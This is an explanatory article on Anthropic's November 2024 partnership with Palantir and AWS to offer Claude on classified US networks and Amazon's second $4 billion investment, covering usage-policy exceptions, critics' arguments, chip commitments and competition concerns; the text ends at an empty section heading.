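# Anthropic in November 2024: the Palantir defense partnership and Amazon's second $4 billion investment

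## Anthropic's safety promises, funding and government sales before November 2024

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, summarize documents and produce computer code. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic announced with the data-analysis firm Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude on classified systems. On November 22, Amazon invested another $4 billion in the company. Anthropic had presented itself from the start as the AI company most concerned with safety, so both critics and defenders judged its military work against its earlier written promises.

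### Founding and legal form

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements there over AI safety. They included Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, and that its founders were not confident "it will go well". It called itself "an AI safety and research company" in its terms of service. Its reputation for safety also had commercial value, because it set Claude apart from OpenAI's products for cautious business customers.

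Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and that later certificates, up to 2024, replaced this phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity."

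Outsiders can do little to enforce this duty. The stated benefit does not create a duty to members of the public, and the company must report its progress only to its stockholders, once every two years. Stockholders can sue over the balancing only if they together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, directors have met their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first Delaware ruling on these duties came in July 2026, after Anthropic had made its 2024 agreements. The case concerned another company, and the judge applied this lenient test and dismissed the claims (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Anthropic's directors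 were therefore free to turn down profitable work for the public benefit, but the law did not require them to refuse any particular customer.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous the model could be. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program is at ASL-1. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as some ability to give instructions for building a biological weapon, but whose information is too unreliable to be useful or adds nothing to what a search engine would find. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic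 classified Claude as ASL-2 at the time, and accepted that it would have to pause training if its models grew more capable faster than it could build safeguards for them.

The company revised the policy in October 2024, and the revised version was in force that November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until adequate safeguards were in place. The entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, records that current models had to meet the ASL-2 standards.

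The policy covers only catastrophic risk, which its first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. An intelligence agency's use of an ASL-2 model to read intercepted messages falls far below that threshold. A separate document, the Usage Policy, sets the rules on who may use Claude and for what, and most of the later argument over military work is about those rules.

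### Money and computing power

Anthropic's founders wanted to study the most capable AI systems, which meant they had to build them. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote in *The Checklist*, a September 2024 essay, that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and that a shortage of computing power or a botched training run would put that access at risk. An obvious objection is that a safety company in this position has the same commercial needs as its rivals and helps to speed up the race it worries about. Anthropic answered that strict rules at a leading company could set off a "race to the top", in which competitors would have to solve safety problems before they could build larger models.

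Anthropic's costs far exceeded its sales of Claude. The Decoder puts the company's 2024 margin at minus 109 percent, including non-paying users, which means costs of more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

Amazon supplied the largest part of the difference. In September 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. It first paid $1.25 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics, and added the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024, as Day and Metz reported in *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup* (2024). CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024), citing Amazon's regulatory filing, describes both payments as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

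The deal also made AWS Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*. Anthropic agreed to use Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's chips for training and running AI models, alongside its existing hardware. It also agreed to make Claude more widely available through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which AWS customers rent AI models. Amazon was now an investor in Anthropic, its main supplier and one of its sales channels. Anthropic stressed that its governance would not change and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, would continue to guide it under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

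Google had also backed Anthropic, investing $300 million in late 2022 and gaining it as a cloud customer. Amazon was therefore the second large technology company to invest, as Confino noted in *What is Anthropic?* (2023). In October 2023, a month after the Amazon deal, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Court documents later showed that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic and that its contract capped its stake at 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Having two competing cloud companies as investors gave Anthropic some protection against depending on either. However, Amazon accounted for more than half of the roughly $7.6 billion that Anthropic had raised by early November 2024, including money promised but not yet paid.

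### The June 2024 terms for government customers

AWS also gave Anthropic a way to sell to government, because it runs separate cloud services for public agencies that cannot put their data on ordinary commercial systems. In June 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the smaller two of the three Claude 3 models, were available through two of these services. One was the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a software catalog for the intelligence agencies, and the other was AWS GovCloud, which serves US government customers more widely. Most of the uses Anthropic suggested were civilian: better services for citizens, document review, policy analysis and realistic training scenarios.

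The second half of the announcement covered what agencies could do with the models. It built on the general Usage Policy, which applied to every customer. In the version effective June 6, *Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic reserved the right to sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". It could do so if it judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm, and the policy provided for no outside review of that judgment.

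Anthropic had now used that right to write "a set of contractual exceptions" for "carefully selected government agencies", which it did not name. The exceptions let those agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were work against human traffickers, the detection of secret operations to sway opinion or commit sabotage, and early warning that armed forces might be about to act. Anthropic said such a warning would open a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter those activities.

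All other restrictions in the Usage Policy were to stay in place. Anthropic listed four areas: "disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations". A shorter version of the terms on its help-center website also listed "domestic surveillance".

The exceptions applied "at present" only to models at ASL-2. On its help-center page, Anthropic excluded systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities, which is its definition of ASL-3. The words "at present" left the company free to extend the exceptions to stronger models later. Anthropic promised to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly but did not say it would publish the results.

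Intelligence work needed an exception because the general policy forbade customers to track a person's location or communications without consent, which is much of what foreign intelligence agencies do. The same clause forbade "facial recognition, battlefield management applications or predictive policing". Anthropic did not mention battlefield management in its June announcement, so on a plain reading that ban remained in place along with all the others. The general policy's weapons clause covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. The announcement went further by also mentioning their use.

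Under these terms, an analyst could ask Claude to summarize reports of foreign troops massing at a border, but not to design a missile or write propaganda. The terms are harder to apply when an analyst uses Claude to work out where a foreign commander is staying. That is foreign intelligence analysis and may be legal, but a colleague could pass the answer to the crew of an armed drone an hour later. Anthropic's terms distinguish between kinds of task, and these overlap in military practice.

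It is also unclear whether the published terms were complete. Anthropic's help-center page introduced foreign intelligence analysis with "for example", so it could be the only exception or one of several. The contracts were not public. The company listed an agency's willingness to engage in "ongoing dialogue" among the factors it would weigh in adapting its restrictions, which suggests that it expected to settle hard cases by talking to the customer.

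### Palantir and the autumn of 2024

Palantir, which would later bring Claude to classified networks, sells software that combines data from many sources so that analysts can search it and find connections. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded the company in 2003, and In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm with ties to the CIA, invested early. By 2013 its customers included the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Marine Corps. Intelligence agencies and armed forces, including Ukraine's, use its best-known product, Gotham. A newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), lets customers run language models on their own data. Palantir also has commercial clients, but Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) says it has mainly served government and defense.

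Those customers made Palantir controversial. Police departments used Gotham to analyze crime, and civil liberties groups called this predictive policing, a label Karp, the chief executive, rejects. US immigration authorities used Palantir's software in their investigations, which brought years of protest. In January 2024 the company agreed to supply Israel's defense ministry during the war in Gaza. Palantir's defenders reply that it neither collects nor owns the data and only helps customers analyze what they already hold. This answers the charge of spying more directly than it answers complaints about what the police or the army do with the analysis.

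Other AI companies were also moving toward selling to these customers. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its usage policies' blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses. In August Palantir and Microsoft agreed to offer Palantir's products with OpenAI's GPT-4 in Microsoft's clouds for secret and top secret work. Palantir was therefore already planning to use a rival's model on classified networks before it partnered with Anthropic.

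The Biden administration encouraged the trend with a National Security Memorandum on AI, issued on October 24, 2024, which told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster and to remove obstacles to buying them. A companion framework barred agencies from, among other things, using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights or to take humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. This combination was convenient for a company with Anthropic's views, since the government was asking for frontier models while accepting some restrictions on their use.

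Meta followed on November 4 with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Its license for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, had previously prohibited military use. Meta's partners included Palantir and AWS. Anthropic had written its own exceptions more than four months earlier. Donald Trump, whose prominent supporters included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, won the presidential election on November 5. Anthropic and Palantir announced their agreement two days later.

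## The agreement with Palantir and AWS, and the argument over it

Anthropic and Palantir announced in a joint press release on November 7, 2024, that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models in Palantir's AIP software on AWS's cloud. Claude had become available there earlier that month.

The agreement let Anthropic reach classified customers through Palantir and AWS without first building an accredited system of its own. Companies need accreditation to provide software for sensitive government work, and Palantir and AWS already had it. Axios noted that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage.

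### How the system worked

Anthropic supplied the models, which ran on Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for building and running machine-learning models. Officials used the models through AIP. The whole system ran in a Palantir computing environment that AWS supported and the Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited at Impact Level 6 (IL6). IL6 is the Defense Department's standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret".

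Suppose a defense analyst has 300 secret reports about a foreign port and needs every mention of a particular ship. She logs in to AIP and types her request. AIP gathers the reports she has permission to read and sends their text to Claude with her instruction. SageMaker runs the model inside the accredited environment, and Claude returns a list of passages and a short summary. AIP displays them, and the analyst checks them against the reports before deciding what to tell her superiors. The companies published only an outline of the system, so the real steps may differ in detail, but nothing in that outline requires the reports to leave the accredited environment or involves Anthropic's staff in handling the request.

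### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic and Palantir listed general office and analytical tasks: processing large amounts of complex data, identifying patterns and trends, and reviewing and preparing documents. They also said that Claude would help officials make better-informed decisions in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Officials, not Claude, would therefore have the formal power to decide, but the companies did not say how carefully officials must check Claude's output first. Even an officer who approves a recommendation after ten seconds keeps that authority. One critic of the deal pointed out that military AI systems already generate targets faster than people can.

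The companies did not disclose the agencies involved, the price or the terms of the contracts. Although the headline of their release referred to "defense operations" as well as intelligence, they did not mention the Usage Policy or the government exceptions of June 2024, so readers of the release alone could not have known that any use was prohibited. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the companies were now offering this advantage to "the U.S. government and its allies", but did not name the allies.

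Sankar also said that Palantir was "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". This claim covers only Claude and compares Palantir only with Anthropic's other partners, so it could be true even if another company's model had reached classified systems earlier. Later claims were broader. Scientific American described Claude as, "by public accounts", the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* quotes an Anthropic spokesman who called the company the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified networks. The 2024 announcement does not establish either claim, and Palantir's earlier plan to offer GPT-4 for classified work is a reason to treat both with caution.

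### Whether the deal contradicted Anthropic's safety mission

Futurism wrote "So much for putting safety first" of the agreement, which it found at odds with Anthropic's claim to put "safety at the frontier". It objected partly to the choice of Palantir, which had won a $480 million US Army contract earlier in 2024 for the Maven Smart System, an AI tool for identifying targets. Futurism also asked whether Anthropic was simply motivated by money as it prepared to raise funds at a rumored valuation of $40 billion.

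Another critic concluded that AI safety, for Anthropic, now meant preventing AI from doing unintended harm rather than preventing harm in general. Researchers do distinguish accidents, in which a system does something nobody wanted, from misuse, in which it does what a harmful user asks. But the charge goes too far as a description of Anthropic's rules, because the company still prohibited many deliberate harms, such as weapons design and disinformation, even for government customers. It more fairly describes whom Anthropic trusted, since the company treated tracking a person without consent as misuse when an ordinary customer did it but could permit an intelligence agency to do it lawfully abroad.

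Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the agreement in *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that he had run the post by Anthropic before publishing it, but that the views were his own. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, and that trying to stop it from using AI "is not a viable strategy". He accepted that some uses would need very careful thought, but considered intelligence analysis "definitely fine".

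Hubinger also warned against what he called "Everything-Bagel AI Safety". He took the phrase from the journalist Ezra Klein, who had argued that liberal governments cripple their own projects by attaching too many goals to them. Hubinger worried that people would demand that a safety company prevent every possible misuse by the government, distracting it from catastrophic risks.

A self-described "common critic of Anthropic" largely agreed with him, and thought that the risks from AI hardly depend on military technology or intelligence analysis. But this critic still worried that work with the Defense Department might cloud Anthropic's thinking and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company to account. In a later discussion on evhub's page, another commenter argued for putting accidents before misuse because everyone can agree that human extinction is bad, whereas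 fighting misuse usually means entering conflicts in which one side's gain is another's loss. That is a reasonable basis for choosing research projects but a weaker defense of the Palantir agreement, because a company that supplies one country's armed forces has already entered such a conflict.

Stephen Fowler, also writing on LessWrong, called Hubinger's explanation "overly convenient" because it did not put Hubinger's job at risk. Fowler asked what future event would persuade Hubinger that the partnership had been a mistake. He gave a hypothetical example in which a pro-American despot tortures to death tens of thousands of union activists and their families, using a list of sympathizers that the United States compiled by analyzing social media and phone data with Claude. Fowler later admitted that his opening had been too confrontational, but maintained that his questions deserved an answer.

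The example is extreme, but it shows a weakness in the June terms. The targets would be foreigners, so the ban on domestic surveillance would not protect them, and the analysis might well be legal. Anthropic prohibited all users from facilitating "any act of violence or intimidation" and had kept that rule in force for government agencies, but an analyst who did not know what the ally intended to do with the list would have no reason to think the rule applied.

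Ben Pace, another commenter, found it odd that Fowler had chosen to challenge Anthropic's staff over this issue. Pace considered work with the military far less risky than Anthropic's main business, which in his view was building AI that might kill everyone. He complained that the company's leaders had almost never debated that business in public with serious critics such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

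### Whether Anthropic could enforce its rules

One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the announcement did not limit Claude to intelligence analysis. The commenter added that US agencies run disinformation campaigns, including one against vaccines in the Philippines, and that no public information showed Anthropic had blocked such uses. A second Anthropic employee checked internally and replied that the partnership was "still subject to the same terms" as the June announcement. If so, every ban Anthropic had kept in June also applied to agencies using Claude through Palantir.

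This did not satisfy the skeptics. One commenter noted that the published terms left room for further exceptions, and suggested that very few employees had seen the contracts. The commenter recalled that the documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown US agencies exceeding legal limits on surveillance, and that Facebook's rules against disinformation had not stopped those agencies from spreading it there. If Anthropic could not see how agencies used Claude, the commenter argued, a contract would not stop them from putting it to a forbidden use they considered important. The commenter proposed that Anthropic publish every exception and have a few employees inspect how agencies used the models.

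The second employee's answer established which rules applied, but not how Anthropic would detect a violation. For ordinary customers, Anthropic promised "detections and monitoring" by its Trust and Safety team, which could slow, suspend or end a violator's access. The company did not say in its announcement whether it could do anything similar on Palantir's classified system, where its staff would presumably need security clearances and permission to read the requests. There may have been other safeguards, since agencies have their own lawyers and inspectors general, Palantir could keep records, and Claude's training would lead it to refuse some harmful requests. But the lawyers and inspectors work for the government, and Palantir had a commercial interest in keeping the government as a customer.

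Better monitoring would still have left disputes about what the rules meant. During the 2026 conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" try to interpret a phrase like "illegal surveillance of Americans". An exception for "legally authorized" analysis depends heavily on how the government reads the law. Palantir's role as intermediary also became an issue in that conflict, and Anthropic told Semafor that it had not raised concerns with industry partners outside routine technical discussions.

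Another commenter on LessWrong thought that people should not read usage policies as commitments. The commenter expected Anthropic to permit weapons development if it became profitable enough, and said that outsiders could not then accuse the company of breaking a promise. Anthropic had told users that it would update the policy as its technology and the associated risks evolved. A signed contract is firmer than a policy, but the parties can amend it, and Anthropic had not promised to announce such changes. One participant guessed that Anthropic's restrictions on weapons were already too strict, because stronger US security is valuable, but also thought that some autonomous weapons would make coups and loss of control over AI easier.

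### Errors, leaks and the effects of military training

Futurism raised a more practical objection, that chatbots invent facts and have a reputation for leaking sensitive information. The IL6 environment partly addresses the risk of leaks by keeping classified text on accredited servers. It does not stop Claude from misreading a report or inventing a detail, and the only safeguard against such errors in the announcement was that an official makes the final decision.

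Sankar's main example of success shows why this safeguard may be weak. He said that a large American insurer had used 78 AI agents, built with AIP and Claude, to automate much of its underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), cutting the work from two weeks to three hours. People can save that much time only by reading far less of the material themselves, so they can catch fewer mistakes. An analyst who asks for a summary of 300 reports because she has no time to read them cannot easily tell if it leaves out the most important one.

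Anthropic's published rules required a qualified professional to review Claude's output when customers used it for advice or decisions that directly affected individuals in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment or housing. The list did not include intelligence or defense work, so the rules did not require human review of an intelligence assessment of a particular person. The government contracts may have contained such a requirement, but Anthropic did not publish them.

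Another commenter raised a different objection, about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The commenter saw only about a 15 percent chance that methods similar to today's would be enough to align powerful AI. If they are enough, the commenter argued, it will be because training strongly shapes how models behave, and training models for lethal or adversarial work could then make them more dangerous in general. The commenter did not claim to have proved this, but thought people should not dismiss such an obvious concern without good counterarguments.

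The concern did not apply directly to the 2024 agreement. Anthropic and Palantir offered agencies the existing Claude 3 and 3.5 models and said nothing about training them for military purposes. The concern became more relevant when Anthropic later began supplying models customized for national security customers, although customizing a model to handle intelligence documents is very different from training it to fight.

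### Whether refusing would have made a difference

One defender of the agreement on LessWrong said that its opponents seemed to imagine the US government would otherwise have no language models. The defender thought the government was far more likely to build its own on the large computing clusters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Another commenter replied that this might be better, since the NSA would not sell its models to countries like Saudi Arabia and could more easily stop employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere. Another fear was that the agreement would weaken the moral inhibitions of San Francisco's engineers, and that their companies would eventually sell the best surveillance tools to dictators.

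Tao Lin leaned toward supporting the partnership but doubted evhub's claim that nobody could keep the government from using AI. Lin said that bureaucracy holds up many military projects, and that an exclusive deal with an older defense contractor might delay the military's AI projects by two years or more.

By November 2024, however, the agencies could get models from companies other than Anthropic without building their own. Palantir and Microsoft had agreed to offer GPT-4 for classified work, and Axios reported that Scale AI was selling Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model. If Anthropic had refused, the agencies would still have had models to use, though the refusal would probably have changed which ones they used and perhaps how good they were.

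This weakens both the accusation that Anthropic gave the military something it could not have had otherwise and any claim that national security depended on Anthropic's help. The case for the agreement then has to rest on what Anthropic could achieve by taking part, such as setting tighter restrictions than its competitors would demand or influencing government policy on AI. One commenter also suggested that Anthropic might gain experience in running its models in high-security environments. The restrictions matter most to the company's safety claims, and they are worth little if Anthropic cannot enforce them.

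### Amodei's case for military AI in democracies

Hubinger had argued that the US government would use AI whatever Anthropic did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the stronger argument that democracies ought to lead in military AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in powerful AI and use it to achieve military superiority. The coalition would share the technology's benefits with countries that supported the coalition, gradually isolating its adversaries. In Platformer's summary, Amodei believes democracies have a legitimate interest in military tools that use AI.

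*Claude the snitch* (2025), a blog post that copies the passage from Wikipedia, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic was seeking "the middle ground" on military uses of AI. He said that a complete refusal to use AI in defense and intelligence "doesn't make sense to me", and that it was "just as crazy" to build anything the military might want, "up to and including doomsday weapons".

His argument for military superiority does not establish where that middle ground lies. Armed forces trying to stay ahead of their rivals will want AI for choosing targets, managing battles and attacking enemy computer networks, and Anthropic's published rules prohibited or restricted all of these uses in 2024. As competition with authoritarian states becomes more urgent, withholding Claude from such work becomes harder to justify.

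Critics of the essay objected to the competition itself. J Bostock, writing on evhub's page some time after the Palantir announcement, read it as a call for the US government to seek global hegemony through AI. Another commenter there wondered whether Amodei's support for an entente had helped speed up an international race, and wanted Anthropic to do more to cooperate with Chinese AI leaders. Amodei's case also depends on democracies respecting their own citizens' rights when they use the technology. Platformer argued during the 2026 dispute that parts of the US government were already doing what he had warned about in his essays.

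## Amazon's second $4 billion and the move to Amazon's chips

On November 22, 2024, fifteen days after the Palantir announcement, Amazon said it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic, bringing its total to $8 billion. Anthropic said Amazon would remain a minority investor and that AWS was now its "primary cloud and training partner". AWS had been its primary cloud provider since 2023, but the training role was new and meant that Anthropic would build its next models mainly on Amazon's machines.

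### The terms

Amazon stated that Anthropic "will use" its Trainium and Inferentia chips to train and run future models. Anthropic wrote, slightly less firmly, that it "plan[s] to leverage" the hardware to train its most advanced models. Neither company said what share of the training would run on Amazon's chips, how long the arrangement would last, or how much Anthropic had to spend. The word "primary" implies most of the work but allows for other suppliers.

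AWS customers would also be the only ones able to fine-tune each new Claude model for a period after its release. Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples. An insurer, for instance, could fine-tune Claude on several thousand of its past claim decisions to get a version that follows the company's categories and style.

### How Amazon paid

Amazon's second $4 billion investment was a little more than ten times Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million.

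Amazon invested the second $4 billion in three installments. Amazon (2026) disclosed in its annual report for 2025 that it had bought $5.3 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes by the end of 2024. The first investment made up $4 billion of that, so the first installment of the second was $1.3 billion, more than three times Anthropic's 2024 revenue. Amazon bought another $1.3 billion of notes in the second quarter of 2025 and the final $1.4 billion in the fourth, about a year after the announcement.

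Amazon exchanged some of its notes for nonvoting preferred stock during 2025. At the end of that year it valued the stock at about $14.8 billion and the remaining notes at about $45.8 billion, or roughly $60 billion on paper from $8 billion in cash. The gain was so large because the notes fixed a low price for the shares. That price was roughly $2.09 a share for notes bought in one of the first two years and $5.05 for notes bought in the other, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the higher price, $1 million of notes converts to about 198,000 shares, which were worth $16.4 million at Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price of $83.

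### Why Amazon wanted Claude on Trainium

A language model is a very large set of numbers. To train it, a computer feeds in some text, has the model predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Almost all the arithmetic is multiplication of large grids of numbers, and a training chip can do many of these multiplications at once. No single chip is fast enough, so thousands share the work and constantly exchange results.

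Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, and AWS bought them in large numbers to rent to its customers. Amazon could keep more of the rental money by using its own chip, Trainium. Amazon's executives had said that its chips could cut training costs by as much as 50 percent compared with Nvidia's, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*. Amazon later made a more modest claim for servers with Trainium2, the second generation, saying they offered 30 to 40 percent better performance for the price than its current servers with graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells. At that rate, a job that costs $100 million on the older servers would cost between $71 million and $77 million on Trainium2. Both claims come from Amazon, and a customer would also have to pay to rewrite its software.

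That cost was Amazon's main difficulty. The Decoder noted that Trainium's software was less mature than CUDA, the Nvidia platform that AI developers already used. A company training one of the world's best models on Trainium would quickly find the software's faults, and its success would show other customers that the chips worked.

Others did follow Anthropic, including OpenAI, which Amazon reported in 2026 had committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. (Developers now measure large computing deals by the electricity the chips draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) But Amazon had also invested in both companies, so their choice is weaker evidence of the chips' quality than it seems. Perloff gives better evidence in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers*, citing half a dozen people who use or work with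 the chips to report that software improvements were leading smaller developers to consider moving more of their work to Trainium.

### What Anthropic's engineers contributed

Besides renting Amazon's chips, Anthropic agreed to help develop them and their software. Its engineers were writing "low-level kernels" for Trainium, contributing to Amazon's Neuron software, and working with the chip designers at Annapurna Labs, which is part of AWS.

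A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Most developers don't write kernels by hand but rely on a compiler, software that translates their code into instructions for the chip. A compiler may store the result of one step in the chip's main memory and fetch it back for the next, leaving the arithmetic units idle during the transfer. An engineer who writes the kernel by hand can keep the result close to those units and run the two steps together. If better kernels shorten a 100-day training run by a tenth, Anthropic can use the whole cluster for other work for ten days.

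To do this well, engineers need to know exactly which instructions the chip accepts. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that Nvidia tries to hide this information and that Anthropic had hired people who could reverse engineer it. Amazon agreed to open up Trainium2's instruction set, which Brown called a key benefit of switching.

Neuron includes the compiler and other tools developers use to run models on Amazon's chips. Anthropic's improvements to it can help every AWS customer, including Anthropic's competitors. The work with Annapurna Labs is on chips that do not exist yet. Designers have to decide years ahead how to divide a chip between arithmetic and memory, and Anthropic can tell them where its current models run slowly. According to Amazon, by 2026 the two teams were in contact almost daily about everything from small optimizations to the overall design of the next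 generation of chips.

This work also made it harder for Anthropic to leave Amazon. Kernels written for Trainium do not run on Nvidia's or Google's chips, and only Amazon offers Trainium. Anthropic could move its models elsewhere, but it would have to repeat much of the engineering.

### Whether Amazon made the switch a condition

Before the announcement, the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon wanted Anthropic, in return for its investment, to train more of its models on Trainium servers instead of the Nvidia chips Anthropic preferred. The report, summarized in The Decoder's *Amazon wants Anthropic to switch from Nvidia to Amazon chips*, cited people familiar with the talks. Engadget's *Anthropic will use AWS AI chips after $4 billion Amazon investment* compared the report with the final terms and concluded that Amazon seemed to have got what it wanted.

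The companies confirmed the investment and the commitment to Amazon's chips, but only anonymous sources said that one depended on the other. Brown's comments suggest that Anthropic also had technical reasons to want Trainium. Still, the reported condition is plausible, and the companies openly made a similar arrangement in 2026, when Amazon tied further investment to "certain commercial milestones".

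### Investor, supplier and reseller

The second investment made Amazon a larger shareholder in a company that bought its chips and sold models through its cloud. Amazon also had its own models, called Nova, that competed with Claude. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States examined the relationship.

In September 2024, before the second deal, the British authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for an in-depth investigation under the country's merger rules, because Anthropic's British revenue and the two companies' combined market share there were too small, according to Associated Press' *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2024). The decision covered only whether the rules applied, so it did not establish that the partnership was harmless to competition.

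In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on the contracts behind Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the investors had obtained shares or rights to revenue, some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and promises that the developers would spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, reduce other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the investors sensitive information that their rivals could not get. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

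Anthropic later described much the same risks in its prospectus, the document a company must give to buyers of its shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The cloud companies could see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and they might give computing power first to their own projects or to Anthropic's competitors in which they had invested. Lina Khan, who had opened the US inquiry as the commission's chair, said that the stakes created the deep conflicts that regulators had worried about.

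Sales through the three companies' cloud marketplaces rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and the marketplaces keep a fee on each sale. Amazon has a strong reason not to harm Anthropic, because its stake in Anthropic would lose value. But this protects Anthropic less in an ordinary dispute over fees or who gets the next shipment of chips, where Amazon can gain at Anthropic's expense without threatening the company's survival.

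### How binding "primary" proved

To fulfill the agreement, Amazon first built Project Rainier, a group of data centers full of Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic to use. The cluster had nearly half a million chips at launch, when Amazon said it was the largest in the world. Anthropic used it to train Claude and to run Claude for customers. In its results for the end of 2025, Amazon reported that the cluster had more than 500,000 chips.

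Anthropic also arranged to get computing from Amazon's competitors. In October 2025 it agreed with Google to use up to one million TPUs, Google's equivalent of Trainium. That was about twice the number of chips in Rainier, though one million was a ceiling and the chips differ too much in power for a direct comparison. In November it made a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and that Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A year after naming AWS its primary training partner, Anthropic had large agreements with all three leading American cloud companies and had Nvidia, whose chips Trainium was meant to replace, as an investor.

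Amazon responded in 2026 with a much larger deal. It invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more if the companies reached agreed milestones. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to five gigawatts of capacity. In the announcement, Amazon still called AWS Anthropic's "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

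The spending commitments in the prospectus make the "primary" description harder to accept. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 (about $11 billion a year) and Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 (roughly $16.5 billion a year). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion, so Amazon's guaranteed share was around 14 percent. These minimum payments cover all kinds of computing, and Anthropic could still do most of its training at AWS while running Claude for customers elsewhere. But by late 2026 Anthropic had other suppliers, and Amazon was no longer the largest by guaranteed spending.

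Having several suppliers reduced Anthropic's dependence on Amazon but not its need for money. It owes the minimum payments to Amazon and Google "regardless of actual usage". If it paused the training of a dangerous model, a possibility raised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers but would still have to pay for the rest.

### Amazon's stake when Anthropic went public

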